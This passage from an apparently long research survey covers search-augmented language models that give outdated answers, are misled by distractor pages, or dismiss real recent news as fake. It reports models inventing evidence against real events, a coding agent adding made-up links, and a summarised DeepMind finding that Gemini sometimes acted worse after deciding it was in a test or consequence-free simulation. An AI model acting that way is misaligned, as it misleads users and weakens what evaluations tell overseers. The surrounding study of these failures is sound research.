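Walters and colleagues tested whether reading the page affects the answer. For each of 50 players who had changed clubs, they asked three models to check a claim that named the old club. In one version, the models had to find the player's Wikipedia page in the search results, and in another, the page was already in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly endorsed the claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

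| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. When the test gave it the right page, it made no errors, so it could use the evidence but had not looked at it. GPT-OSS-20B improved almost as much. The test also removed the other search results, so for models that do open pages, it cannot show how much of any improvement came from having the right page and how much from not seeing the wrong ones.

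Qwen3-8B shows a different problem. It almost never endorsed the old club when given no evidence, but did so a third of the time after searching. Memory alone can't explain this increase. The old club's name was in the claim the model had to check, and often in the search results too.

The citations also suggest that the models often had access to the right information. When a model gave an outdated answer to an open question and cited a page for it, the page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. When the answer was current, the cited page contradicted it in only 6 of 694 cases. Users may trust an outdated answer more when it comes with a link, although opening the link would usually reveal the error.

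Models also overlooked outdated facts more often when they weren't asked to check. The researchers gave them short lists of facts about a person or drug, with one outdated line among true ones. GPT-OSS-120B missed the outdated line 17% of the time when asked whether the list was accurate, but left it unflagged 66% of the time (29 of 44 lists) when asked only to add sources. For Luna, the rates were 5% and 12%.

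A long page can also push the original question far back in the context. When the researchers repeated the question after each page a model opened, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed checks of these lists. The models might have corrected some of those 41 on a second attempt anyway, without the repeated question.

### How the old answer wins inside the network

Even with the page in the prompt, models sometimes gave the old club. Walters and colleagues looked for the reason inside three open models.

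A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The **logit lens** applies this final step after a middle layer instead, to see which tokens score highest at that point. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows a reading taken at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

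Walters and colleagues used the lens to compare two answers as follows:

1. They chose a player who had moved, such as Anthony Gordon, who went from Newcastle United to Barcelona.
2. They wrote a prompt with four facts about Gordon, including the outdated one that he plays for Newcastle. It asked for his club and ended with the unfinished sentence "Anthony Gordon plays for".
3. They made a second version that also contained Gordon's current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona.
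4. After each layer, they used the lens to score both clubs as the next words.
5. They subtracted the scores without the page from the scores with it, to measure how far the page had raised the new club and lowered the old one.

In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0. Qwen3-8B answered Barcelona, but GPT-OSS-20B answered Newcastle when given the same prompt.

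The next table gives the average changes over the top third of the layers. Each model has its own scale, so figures can be compared only within the same model.

| Model and answer | Cases | Change for the new club | Change for the old club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, new club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
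| Gemma 4 31B, new club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model gave the old club as its answer, so the model had not ignored the page. But the new club's score rose less than when the model answered correctly, and the old club's score fell much less. When Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B failed, the new club typically ranked above the old one at the start of the upper layers, then dropped below it in the last few. When Gemma failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

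In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) report a similar pattern in 500 questions where a document conflicted with a model's memory. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 128 of these, it lost first place only at the last layer. They attribute the reversal to the parts of the later layers that store facts. They built a method that finds the answer the document supports and cancels whatever those parts contribute against it. Models then followed documents more often. This is only weak support for their explanation, because cancelling the contributions against an answer will raise its score whatever caused the original error.

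Walters and colleagues point out that their analysis is not a causal test. The logit lens reads the computation without changing it. As Lincroft and colleagues explain, a word can rank high at one layer without affecting the answer, and information the model uses may never show up as a high-ranking word. A causal test would copy part of the internal state from a successful run into a failed one and see whether the answer changed. *Where Knowledge Collides* describes such tests on conflicts within a model's memory, where the most influential layers were among the last few. That fits the pattern, but those conflicts did not involve a retrieved page.

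I think a more important limitation of the design is that the prompt includes the old club. When Newcastle overtakes Barcelona, the model may be recalling Newcastle from training or copying it from the list of facts a few lines earlier. The analysis therefore shows an outdated claim overriding a page, but not that the claim came from memory.

### Harder questions and where they go wrong

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found far more errors. They tested models on TREKBench-Wild, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts that they selected from three earlier datasets. The set has 49 multi-step questions from FreshQA, 31 questions from InfoDeepSeek, a dataset for models that search repeatedly, and 64 from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until the best models of the time consistently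 failed it. The table gives the models' scores at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

To find out why a model failed, Hu and colleagues built TREKTrace, which runs two tests on each wrong answer.

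TREKTrace first checks whether the pages known to contain the answer appear in the search results. If they don't, a language model looks for the same information on the other pages returned. If the information is missing there too, the language model checks the queries. The fault counts as **bad queries** if they had the wrong person or date or didn't cover the missing fact, and as **failed retrieval** if they were sensible.

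The second test checks how the model uses the evidence by having it answer again with only the right pages. If it still fails, TREKTrace attributes the failure to **misreading**, which Hu and colleagues call "interpretation". If it succeeds, it answers once more with the right pages mixed in with everything the original search returned. A failure here is **distraction**, because the model answered correctly without the other pages.

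TREKTrace runs both tests on every failure, so one answer can have two labels. This is useful because fixing a bad query won't help if the model would have misread the page anyway. When two people reviewed 94 failures by hand, their labels almost always matched TREKTrace's.

Hu and colleagues applied it to the two highest-scoring systems. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved misreading or distraction, and 27.8% involved bad queries or failed retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem, but misreading became more common as the questions got harder.

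An example of distraction is a question about who has won the most Album of the Year Grammys. An old page may report a tie between two sound engineers that has since been broken. A newer page may name Taylor Swift, who has won the most as an artist but not the most overall. Choosing the newest page would then give the wrong answer. (In a companion test with fixed sets of documents, pages like the second one and planted falsehoods did more damage than outdated pages alone.)

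Hu and colleagues appear to have reviewed only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the percentages and significance tests. They had first excluded correct answers that graders had marked wrong, some because the answer key was out of date. The scores in the table still count those answers as wrong, so they are somewhat too low.

TREKTrace also counts a page as found if its address appears in the search results, even if the model never opened it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) classifies not opening the right page as a separate error, a selection failure. In one of its examples, the search results included three of the four pages with evidence for the right answer, the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. The model instead opened parts of a page listing the world's largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". TREKTrace has no label for selection failures, so some of the failures it places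 after retrieval may be of this kind.

### The bottleneck depends on the search tool

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that most failures happen after retrieval applies to strong models with good search tools. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's search, but 43.1% with Claude's search tool, 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last three scores are below the 48.6% it scored without search. The poorer search results may have led it to abandon correct answers it had learned in training, which is the opposite of relying too much on memory. Qwen3.8-27B answered fewer questions correctly without search, and every search tool improved its score.

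Other researchers disagree about the main cause of failure, probably for similar reasons. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts find the earliest decisive error in 1,243 failed searches by open models. The most common was mishandling candidate answers, at 27.2%, ahead of gaps in the search itself. But they kept only failures that an expert could explain from the search record, which may have excluded some cases where the evidence never turned up. By contrast, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) attributes most errors to missing evidence in five of the six systems it covers. All six used the same search method, and the usual fault was a poor query.

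### Rare errors and frequent errors

Three open models scored much higher in Walters and colleagues' study than in Hu and colleagues' study. GPT-OSS-120B scored 92% in the first and 35% in the second, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning scored 90% and 17%, and Qwen3-8B scored 86% and 16%.

These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Walters and colleagues mostly asked for one fact and guaranteed that the right page was available. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions require a model to find and combine several facts, so small error rates compound. If a model finds each fact correctly 93.5% of the time, as Luna did, and its errors are independent, it will find all five facts for a five-part question only 71% of the time, and it can still combine them incorrectly. Questions that people chose because models failed them will also produce a high error rate, which is weak evidence of how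 often models fail on ordinary questions.

For a simple question such as who runs a company, the first study is therefore the better guide, and a current model with search will usually be right. The study's error rates may still be lower than those in everyday conversation, because most of its prompts required a fixed answer line that allowed "cannot verify". In a test without search, adding this line made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to endorse a false claim than when it replied freely.

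### How much of this is memory?

Before blaming an outdated answer on the model's memory, we would want to see the model give that answer without any documents and again after reading a page that clearly corrects it. Few of the failures in either study meet this standard.

Gemma's errors about football and basketball players come closest to meeting the first half of the standard. It endorsed the old club in half of the cases where it had no evidence, so it may have relied on memory when it searched without opening a page. But it dropped the old club every time it had the page, so its memory was easy to correct. Qwen3-8B fails the first half of the standard because it rarely endorsed the old club until it searched. Memory may have overridden the page in some of the failures in the layer analysis, but we can't tell how many because the old club was also in the prompt.

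In the PayPal case, the model failed at both searching and reading. It wrote a query that favoured the old answer, then didn't open a page to check it. Memory may have made the old answer seem plausible, but the user's question had already supplied Chriss's name. Most of the failures that Hu and colleagues traced were reading failures, in which the model had the evidence but misread it or was misled by other pages. Only 21 of their 144 questions were explicitly about 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, so its memory would often have helped.

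This fits the earlier experiments with real documents, in which models seldom kept a wrong remembered answer once they had read the right one. It also means that telling a model to trust search results over its memory would fix few of these errors. For a fact that may have changed, a model would do better to leave the old answer out of its query, open at least one page that shows its date, and check that the page answers the exact question.

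## Why do models take real news for fiction?

Most of the outdated answers that Walters, Hu and their colleagues traced came from poor searching or careless reading. In a stranger failure, a model reads a correct report of a recent event and dismisses it as a forgery, a mistake or fiction. Evidence of this comes mainly from conversations that users published in late 2025 and early 2026, most of them with Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT.

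### Gemini and the current year

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, reprinting TechCrunch, Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, the model accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

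Gemini received the same news both times, but from different sources. With search off, everything it had read about 2025 came from one user, who could have forged all of it. A user doesn't control what a search returns, so search results are closer to independent evidence. Some doubt about a lone user's screenshots is reasonable, but the "dead giveaways" are harder to excuse, because Gemini made them up as evidence against real news.

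Turning search on doesn't always stop a model from taking real news for fiction. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, February 2026) quotes reasoning traces from Gemini 3 Pro with search working. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its trace treated the search results as suspect because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term, which suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were at the frontier, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculative. jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after treating the present as an elaborate hypothetical.

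Gemini 2.5 had the same trouble in 2025. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user had shared a security camera picture with the model, which replied that the year on it was wrong. In another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model concluded that the date was June 20, 2024, partly because it could not open links to newer pages. A fault in its browsing tool would have explained the failed links equally well.

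These mistaken dates fit the last drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge, which Pęzik and colleagues placed in June 2024. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists January 2025 as the stated cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 and the whole Gemini 3 line. If Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge also drops off around June 2024, it learned little about the US election that November. That would explain why it called Trump's victory "counterfactual" in one of its traces, even though the election took place before the stated cutoff. If the model had assumed the current date was about a year after its stated cutoff, it would have guessed January 2026 and been off by only a few weeks.

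### Denials of particular events

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. WIRED asked several chatbots about it that morning and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude first said that the capture had not happened, then searched and corrected itself. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot also got the news right.

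CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the error to the software that decides when to search. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024. When CJR's researchers asked the same question two days later, on January 5, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. The comparison is imperfect because far more coverage existed by then. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. CJR's explanation accounts well for why ChatGPT did not know about the raid, but not for why it denied the raid instead of replying that it had no information about that day.

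ChatGPT 5.2 went further on January 6, when Earp asked it why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize (Earp 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*). It answered that she hadn't, and that Earp was probably thinking of the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she had won in 2024. When Earp pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called the sentence factually wrong and recommended a correction. It is unclear whether it had searched.

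Machado won in October 2025. Even the later GPT-5.4's training data ends before then, so ChatGPT 5.2 had probably learned nothing about the award. It correctly recalled her Sakharov Prize, which a journalist could plausibly have confused with the new one. That possibility deserved some weight, but far less than the model gave it. Suppose Machado had a 1 in 300 chance of winning. Suppose also that a *Times* article about her would mention the prize half the time if she had won it, and would wrongly credit her with it once in 10,000 times if she hadn't, which is a generous allowance for confusing the two prizes. Earp's quotation would then have raised the probability that she won to about 94%.

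Similar reports continued into the spring. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) records a long argument from April, apparently with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot still denied that Maduro had been captured. Published cases are scarce after that. Newer models may have improved, operators may have made them search more often, or people may have lost interest in posting about the mistake. Researchers have begun to measure disbelief about the date. One team has written 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. An outside researcher's quick trial found the same disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, though not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

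### From a wrong date to a suspected test

These conversations mix a false belief about the date, disbelief in a particular event, and a belief that somebody has staged the whole situation.

| Model and date | Search | The year | The event | The situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Off at first | Insisted on 2024 | Called 2025 news fake | Suspected the user of a trick |
| ChatGPT, January 3, 2026 | Apparently not used | No sign of an error | Denied Maduro's capture | No sign of suspicion |
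| ChatGPT 5.2, January 6, 2026 | Unclear | No sign of an error | Denied Machado's Nobel | No sign of suspicion |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | On | Treated 2026 as the future | Called search results simulated | Suspected a test |

The ChatGPT cases show that a model can deny an event without any visible confusion about the year. In the Gemini cases, a wrong date seems to have produced the rest. One of jefftk's questions was about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, and the trace suggests this route to the wrong conclusion:

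1. The model starts from the assumption that 2026 is in the future.
2. The search results describe events of 2025 and 2026 in the past tense, so they can't be ordinary news.
3. Somebody must have written them, so they are "almost certainly simulated".
4. The likeliest reason to show a model simulated news is to test how it handles information about the future.
5. The prompt gives the date as February 12, 2026, which is what such a test would do.

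The model should have stopped this reasoning at the first step because of the date in the prompt, but it treated the date as evidence for the last step.

Further evidence then makes little difference under Bayes' rule, because a 2026 date and matching search results would appear both in a careful test and in a real conversation in 2026. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore close to 1. A model that began with a 95% chance that the conversation was real should stay near 95% after reading the pages, and one that began at 1% will stay near 1%. The remedy is a better starting probability, based on how long people use a model after its training cutoff and how rarely ordinary-looking questions are staged. Detail in the pages also helps a little, because inventing hundreds of consistent pages about minor events would take a tester a lot of work.

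A model that suspects a test can still answer correctly. In the same trace, Gemini decided to answer from the search results as if they described current reality, which is sensible whether or not they are simulated. This may be why jefftk saw so few wrong answers. But when asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered whether the system clock was wrong or the user wanted predictions. It then decided to present a forecast as if it were current news, which a user could easily mistake for a report of real events.

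The traces are imperfect evidence of how the model reached its answers. Chatbots often display a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and people publish the extracts they find strangest.

### Candidate explanations

Several explanations fit these cases. They are all hypotheses, and they rest mostly on the same few anecdotes.

One explanation is that nearly everything a model has read about the years after its cutoff was fiction, forecasts or plans. In text from 2024, a sentence about 2026 in the past tense probably comes from a novel or an imagined scenario, so a real page from 2026 resembles one of those. This fits well with Gemini's traces, where it calls real products speculative and news reports hypothetical. It also fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a date in the prompt often doesn't change a model's choice of tense. But every model's training data lacks real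 reports from after its cutoff, and Claude and Gemini accepted the news about Maduro on the same morning that ChatGPT denied it. This gap may be necessary for the error, but other factors must determine whether a model makes it.

Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Many of these tasks take place in artificial settings, with invented companies, documents and dates. A model that treated such a setting as simulated would usually be right, and it might carry the habit into real conversations. This would explain why Gemini is quick to treat an ordinary question as a test. A developer could check by giving the same 2026 pages to copies of a model saved before, during and after this training. If the explanation is right, later copies should be more likely to treat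 the pages as fiction.

Training against manipulation may also contribute. Developers teach models to be suspicious because users try to trick them into unsafe behaviour by telling them odd things about their situation, and attackers plant instructions in web pages. Someone who insists that the year is later than the model assumes, and offers screenshots as proof, resembles an attacker. This explanation fits Karpathy's case best, because Gemini accused him of deceiving it and relented when it found the evidence through its own search. It fits jefftk's case less well, since nobody was pressing the model to believe anything.

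The same suspicion is useful against real propaganda. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They tested popular chatbots on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. Making models less suspicious in general could therefore lead them to repeat more propaganda.

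Finally, some models seem to have become quick to suspect that they are being evaluated. Developers run many evaluations before release, often with contrived scenarios, and models now sometimes mention in their traces that they may be in one. Gemini did so in jefftk's examples, but its suspicion looks more like a result of its disbelief than the cause, because a test would explain why it was seeing news from the "future". The suspicion can still prolong the disbelief.

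These explanations are compatible. They have to explain why a model treats its ignorance of an event as evidence that the event did not happen. The simplest part of the problem needs none of them, because a model without a date or a working search tool will be out of date however it was trained.

### Unusual events that were real

Experiments on detecting fake news give firmer numbers for that last mistake, although they don't test the four explanations. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, built a system with two checkers that both run on GPT-4o. One examines a video's images and text for signs of fakery. The other searches the web for evidence. A small neural network, which the researchers trained on labelled examples, then combines the results. They tested the system on FakeSV, a Chinese set of videos, and FakeTT, a set from TikTok. Their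 counts give these rates:

| Checker | Genuine videos called fake: FakeSV | Genuine videos called fake: FakeTT | Fake videos caught: FakeSV | Fake videos caught: FakeTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 6% | 36% | 50% | 55% |
| With search | 40% | 51% | 71% | 86% |
| Both, combined by the trained network | 23% | 11% | 92% | 82% |

The checker that could search caught more fakes, but it also called 95 of 238 genuine videos fake in one set and 101 of 200 in the other. In a feed where 2% of videos are fake, a "fake" verdict would therefore raise the probability that a video is fake to only 3 or 4%.

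One of its errors concerned a man who fell at a building site, where a steel rod entered his armpit and came out the back of his head. The checker without search called this "highly improbable". The checker with search stopped looking too soon, found no credible report of the accident, and took that as a sign of fabrication. Luo and colleagues point out that English-language news may not have covered the accident, or that local outlets may have described it in different words.

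The same reasoning worked for a video of an asteroid striking the moon, which the checker correctly called fake after finding no reports of an impact. A lack of reports is stronger evidence against an event when such events are usually reported. Suppose a search would find reports of 99.9% of visible asteroid strikes on the moon, but only 20% of accidents on Chinese building sites. Finding nothing would then divide the odds that the strike happened by 1,000, and the odds that the accident happened by only 1.25.

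In another case, the checker without search rejected a video about President Biden partly because it mentioned February 29, 2024, which the checker treated as a nonexistent date even though 2024 was a leap year. Luo and colleagues' account of why the checkers erred rests on only these two mistaken verdicts. The high error rates also may not carry over to current assistants, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the prompt cast it as an expert in detecting fake videos, which encourages suspicion of the videos.

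Newer models vary a great deal. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four of them 1,800 genuine celebrity and general news articles and asked whether each was real or fake. The models could not search.

| Model | Genuine entertainment news called fake | Genuine hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Very low |
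| Gemini 3 Flash | Very low | Very low |

A gossipy writing style doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Lai had a model rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as sober news reports, the share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%. Lai also read the reasons that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave for 85 of their errors. In 41% of these errors, the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as suspect because it seemed impossible to verify. This is the same as the building-site mistake, because most true statements about private lives are also hard to verify.

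The articles come from a collection published by 2020, so they describe events well before any of these models' cutoffs. Gemini 3 Flash rarely called them fake, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro called news from 2026 simulated. Flash and Pro are different models, but the contrast suggests that Gemini's problem is with recent dates rather than surprising news in general. GPT-5.2, which denied that Machado had won the Nobel, also rejected a fair number of ordinary articles, so it may tend to disbelieve news more broadly.

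### What disbelief costs

Even when a model's answer is right, the reasoning takes time and computing power. Much of the reasoning from jefftk's Gemini consisted of theories about why its search results looked as they did.

This mistake also causes problems in practical work. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul showed a Gemini model a picture of a log (a program's record of its own activity) with an entry from 2026, and the model treated the date as a bug. A programmer who believed this could waste hours fixing software that worked. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user found that Google's coding agent had added made-up links as references on a website. The agent then said it had taken 2026 to be in the future. Such explanations after the fact may be wrong, but the Gemini app gave the same user several current, working links.

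A confident denial can do more harm than an outdated answer, because it tells users that their correct information is false. CJR objects in particular to Perplexity's suggestion that people who had read about Maduro's capture had fallen for misinformation. A reader who believes this may come to distrust a newspaper that was accurate, whereas "I have no information about this" would have prompted them to check the news.

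The most serious harm would come from a model that acts in the belief that nothing is real. Pulse Augur's *Google DeepMind* summarises *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, a post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan from the company's language model interpretability team. The team found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that its surroundings were contrived. This reasoning sometimes made such actions more frequent, although people often assume that a model will behave better if it can tell that it is in a test. Typically, Gemini had taken the situation for a puzzle that rewards unconventional solutions, or for a simulation without consequences.

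Those really were tests, so the actions did no damage. But a model that can mistake the year 2026 for a simulation could make the same error while it has access to somebody's email or files. If it treats the company, the customers and the deadline as invented, it may be less careful about deleting a database. Nobody has documented a case where disbelief about the date led to this kind of harm. A cautious agent should still act as though the consequences are real, because mistaking a real situation for a test could do much more harm than the reverse.

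## How well do models tell true reports of recent events from false ones?

A model that treated every page as true would never have denied Maduro's capture, but it would also have repeated every rumour in its search results. Hu and colleagues found that even when a model has the right page, other pages often mislead it. They built a second test to measure which kinds of page mislead models most.

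### Four kinds of misleading page

The test, TREKBench-Ctrl, uses the same 144 questions about fast-changing facts as the live-search test, but the model reads a fixed set of documents instead of searching. The set always includes the pages with the correct answer. The other documents, typically 15 to 20, are distractors, which support a wrong answer. There are four kinds, shown here with the earlier question about who has won the most Album of the Year Grammys.

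| Kind of distractor | Example | Date compared with the correct page | Effect of believing the newest page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A page from before February 2024 reports a tie between two sound engineers | Older | Right answer |
| Off-target | A 2026 page names Taylor Swift, who leads only among artists | Usually newer | Wrong answer |
| Republished | The old page about the tie has a new date in 2026 | Usually newer | Wrong answer |
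| Fabricated | A copy of a correct page credits John Hanes with six wins | The same | No help |

The outdated and off-target pages are real. The researchers made the republished pages by changing dates, and they had a language model write a false answer into copies of the correct pages. The next table shows how often three models answered correctly as the mixture became harder.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
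|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

The number of distractors stayed roughly the same, so the drops come mainly from the type of distractor. On 64 of the questions, giving GPT-5.4-mini 20 outdated pages instead of five made no significant difference.

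In the hardest setting, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly below the 35.4% it had scored on the same questions without documents, so the false pages had cancelled the whole benefit of the correct ones. Qwen3.8-27B recalled much less from training, so even this mix of true and false pages doubled its score from 16.7%.

The hardest setting may be unfair on some questions, because it includes up to five fabricated pages, which can all give the same wrong answer, and the model can't look for the originals. Two people who checked 30 of the questions could always identify the correct answer, but the researchers acknowledge that other questions may be ambiguous.

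### Where believing the newest page fails

When all the distractors are outdated, a model can answer correctly by relying on the newest page. Two earlier tests, LongSeal and HoH-QA, contain almost only outdated distractors, so a model can score well on them this way.

One of the methods that Hu and colleagues tried turns the habit into a formula. It scores each document for relevance and multiplies the score by a weight for recency:

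**recency weight = 2^(−age²)**

Age is in years, counted back from the end of the year the question is about. A one-year-old page gets a weight of 1/2 and a two-year-old page gets 1/16, so outdated pages soon drop down the ranking. But if the correct page dates from March 1 and somebody has redated an old page to December 1, the correct page gets a weight of 0.62 and the old one gets 0.995. The old page then ranks higher if the two are equally relevant. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse in every setting when it answered from the ten highest-ranked documents than when it read all the documents.

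The test's standard prompt also encouraged this mistake. It instructed models to use the documents' dates to find the latest value that still held, and did not mention that a document might be untrustworthy. Models may therefore have made some of the errors on republished pages because they followed the prompt rather than because they judged the pages poorly.

The researchers then swapped labels between documents without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when they swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of correct and false pages. They conclude that models judge evidence more by its labels than by its content.

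The result shows that the models relied on web addresses, which was reasonable as long as the addresses were genuine. The false pages had invented addresses with names such as "totally-real-news", which a sensible reader would distrust. After the addresses were exchanged, the same reader would distrust the correct page. Real deceptive sites usually have more plausible names, so an address is probably less helpful on the open web than it was in this test.

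### Judging the pages before answering

A better method was to have the model filter the documents before answering. The model was instructed to discard anything irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. It listed the documents worth keeping, then answered from those alone. With all four kinds of distractor, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% with addresses visible, and from 34.0% to 43.1% with addresses hidden. Qwen3.8-27B gained about as much. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures, one showing a gain and the other a large loss.

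Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can judge documents better than they do unprompted. But the new method was also the first to mention trustworthiness, which alone may explain part of the gain. When the distractors were only outdated or off-target, the method slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score, from 55.6% to 52.8%, perhaps because the model had discarded some correct pages.

An earlier paper found a similar gap between how models judge evidence when asked and how they use it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models two paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a controversial yes-or-no question, and recorded which paragraph each model's answer agreed with. It also asked the models directly whether they found each paragraph convincing. Their replies correlated only weakly with which paragraph their answers agreed with.

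In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) looked for this gap in how models treat sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to anonymous conspiracy theorists. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, and a character in a fan-fiction story remembers reading $9.5 billion. Every document came with a web address, and they prompted the tested models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

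The table shows how often four models failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction. In the last two columns, the models also had a reliable article in the style of the *New York Times*.

| Model | Answered from the story when it was the only source | Did not give the newspaper's answer when the two disagreed | Included the story's information in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 28.3% | 45.7% |
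| o4-mini | 96.7% | 7.2% | 41.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 8.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 9.3% | 10.0% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the newspaper to the story, so it could tell which was more reliable. But when it had only the story, it almost always repeated the story's answer rather than saying "I don't know". It seems to have compared sources without checking whether the best one was reliable enough. This matters for news because a search may find only one unreliable page in the first hour of a rumour.

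Reasoning helped, but models did not always follow their own conclusions. In one reasoning trace, Gemini wrote that fan fiction "is creative writing, not a factual source" and that it would use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

Models did worse when Ahdritz and Kleiman used real articles from Reuters and unreliable news sites, with a small contradictory detail added to each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the synthetic pairs to 29%, probably because both articles now read like news, so they differed less in style. Gemini's rate rose to 24%, but it replied "I don't know" 22% of the time, which the test counts as an error. That reply is not a serious fault on at least one of the questions, which asked about the colour of Colin Powell's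 shirt.

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they sometimes treated the invented agencies as possibly fictional. The test also required models to abstain when their only source was untrustworthy, so a model got no credit for reporting the figure and explaining that it came from a story.

### How often ordinary searches return falsehoods

Tests full of false pages can make a model look too trusting for the web it actually searches. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) examined real search results. Expert annotators read about nine pages for each of 458 questions, taken from datasets likely to produce disagreement, and decided how the pages were related.

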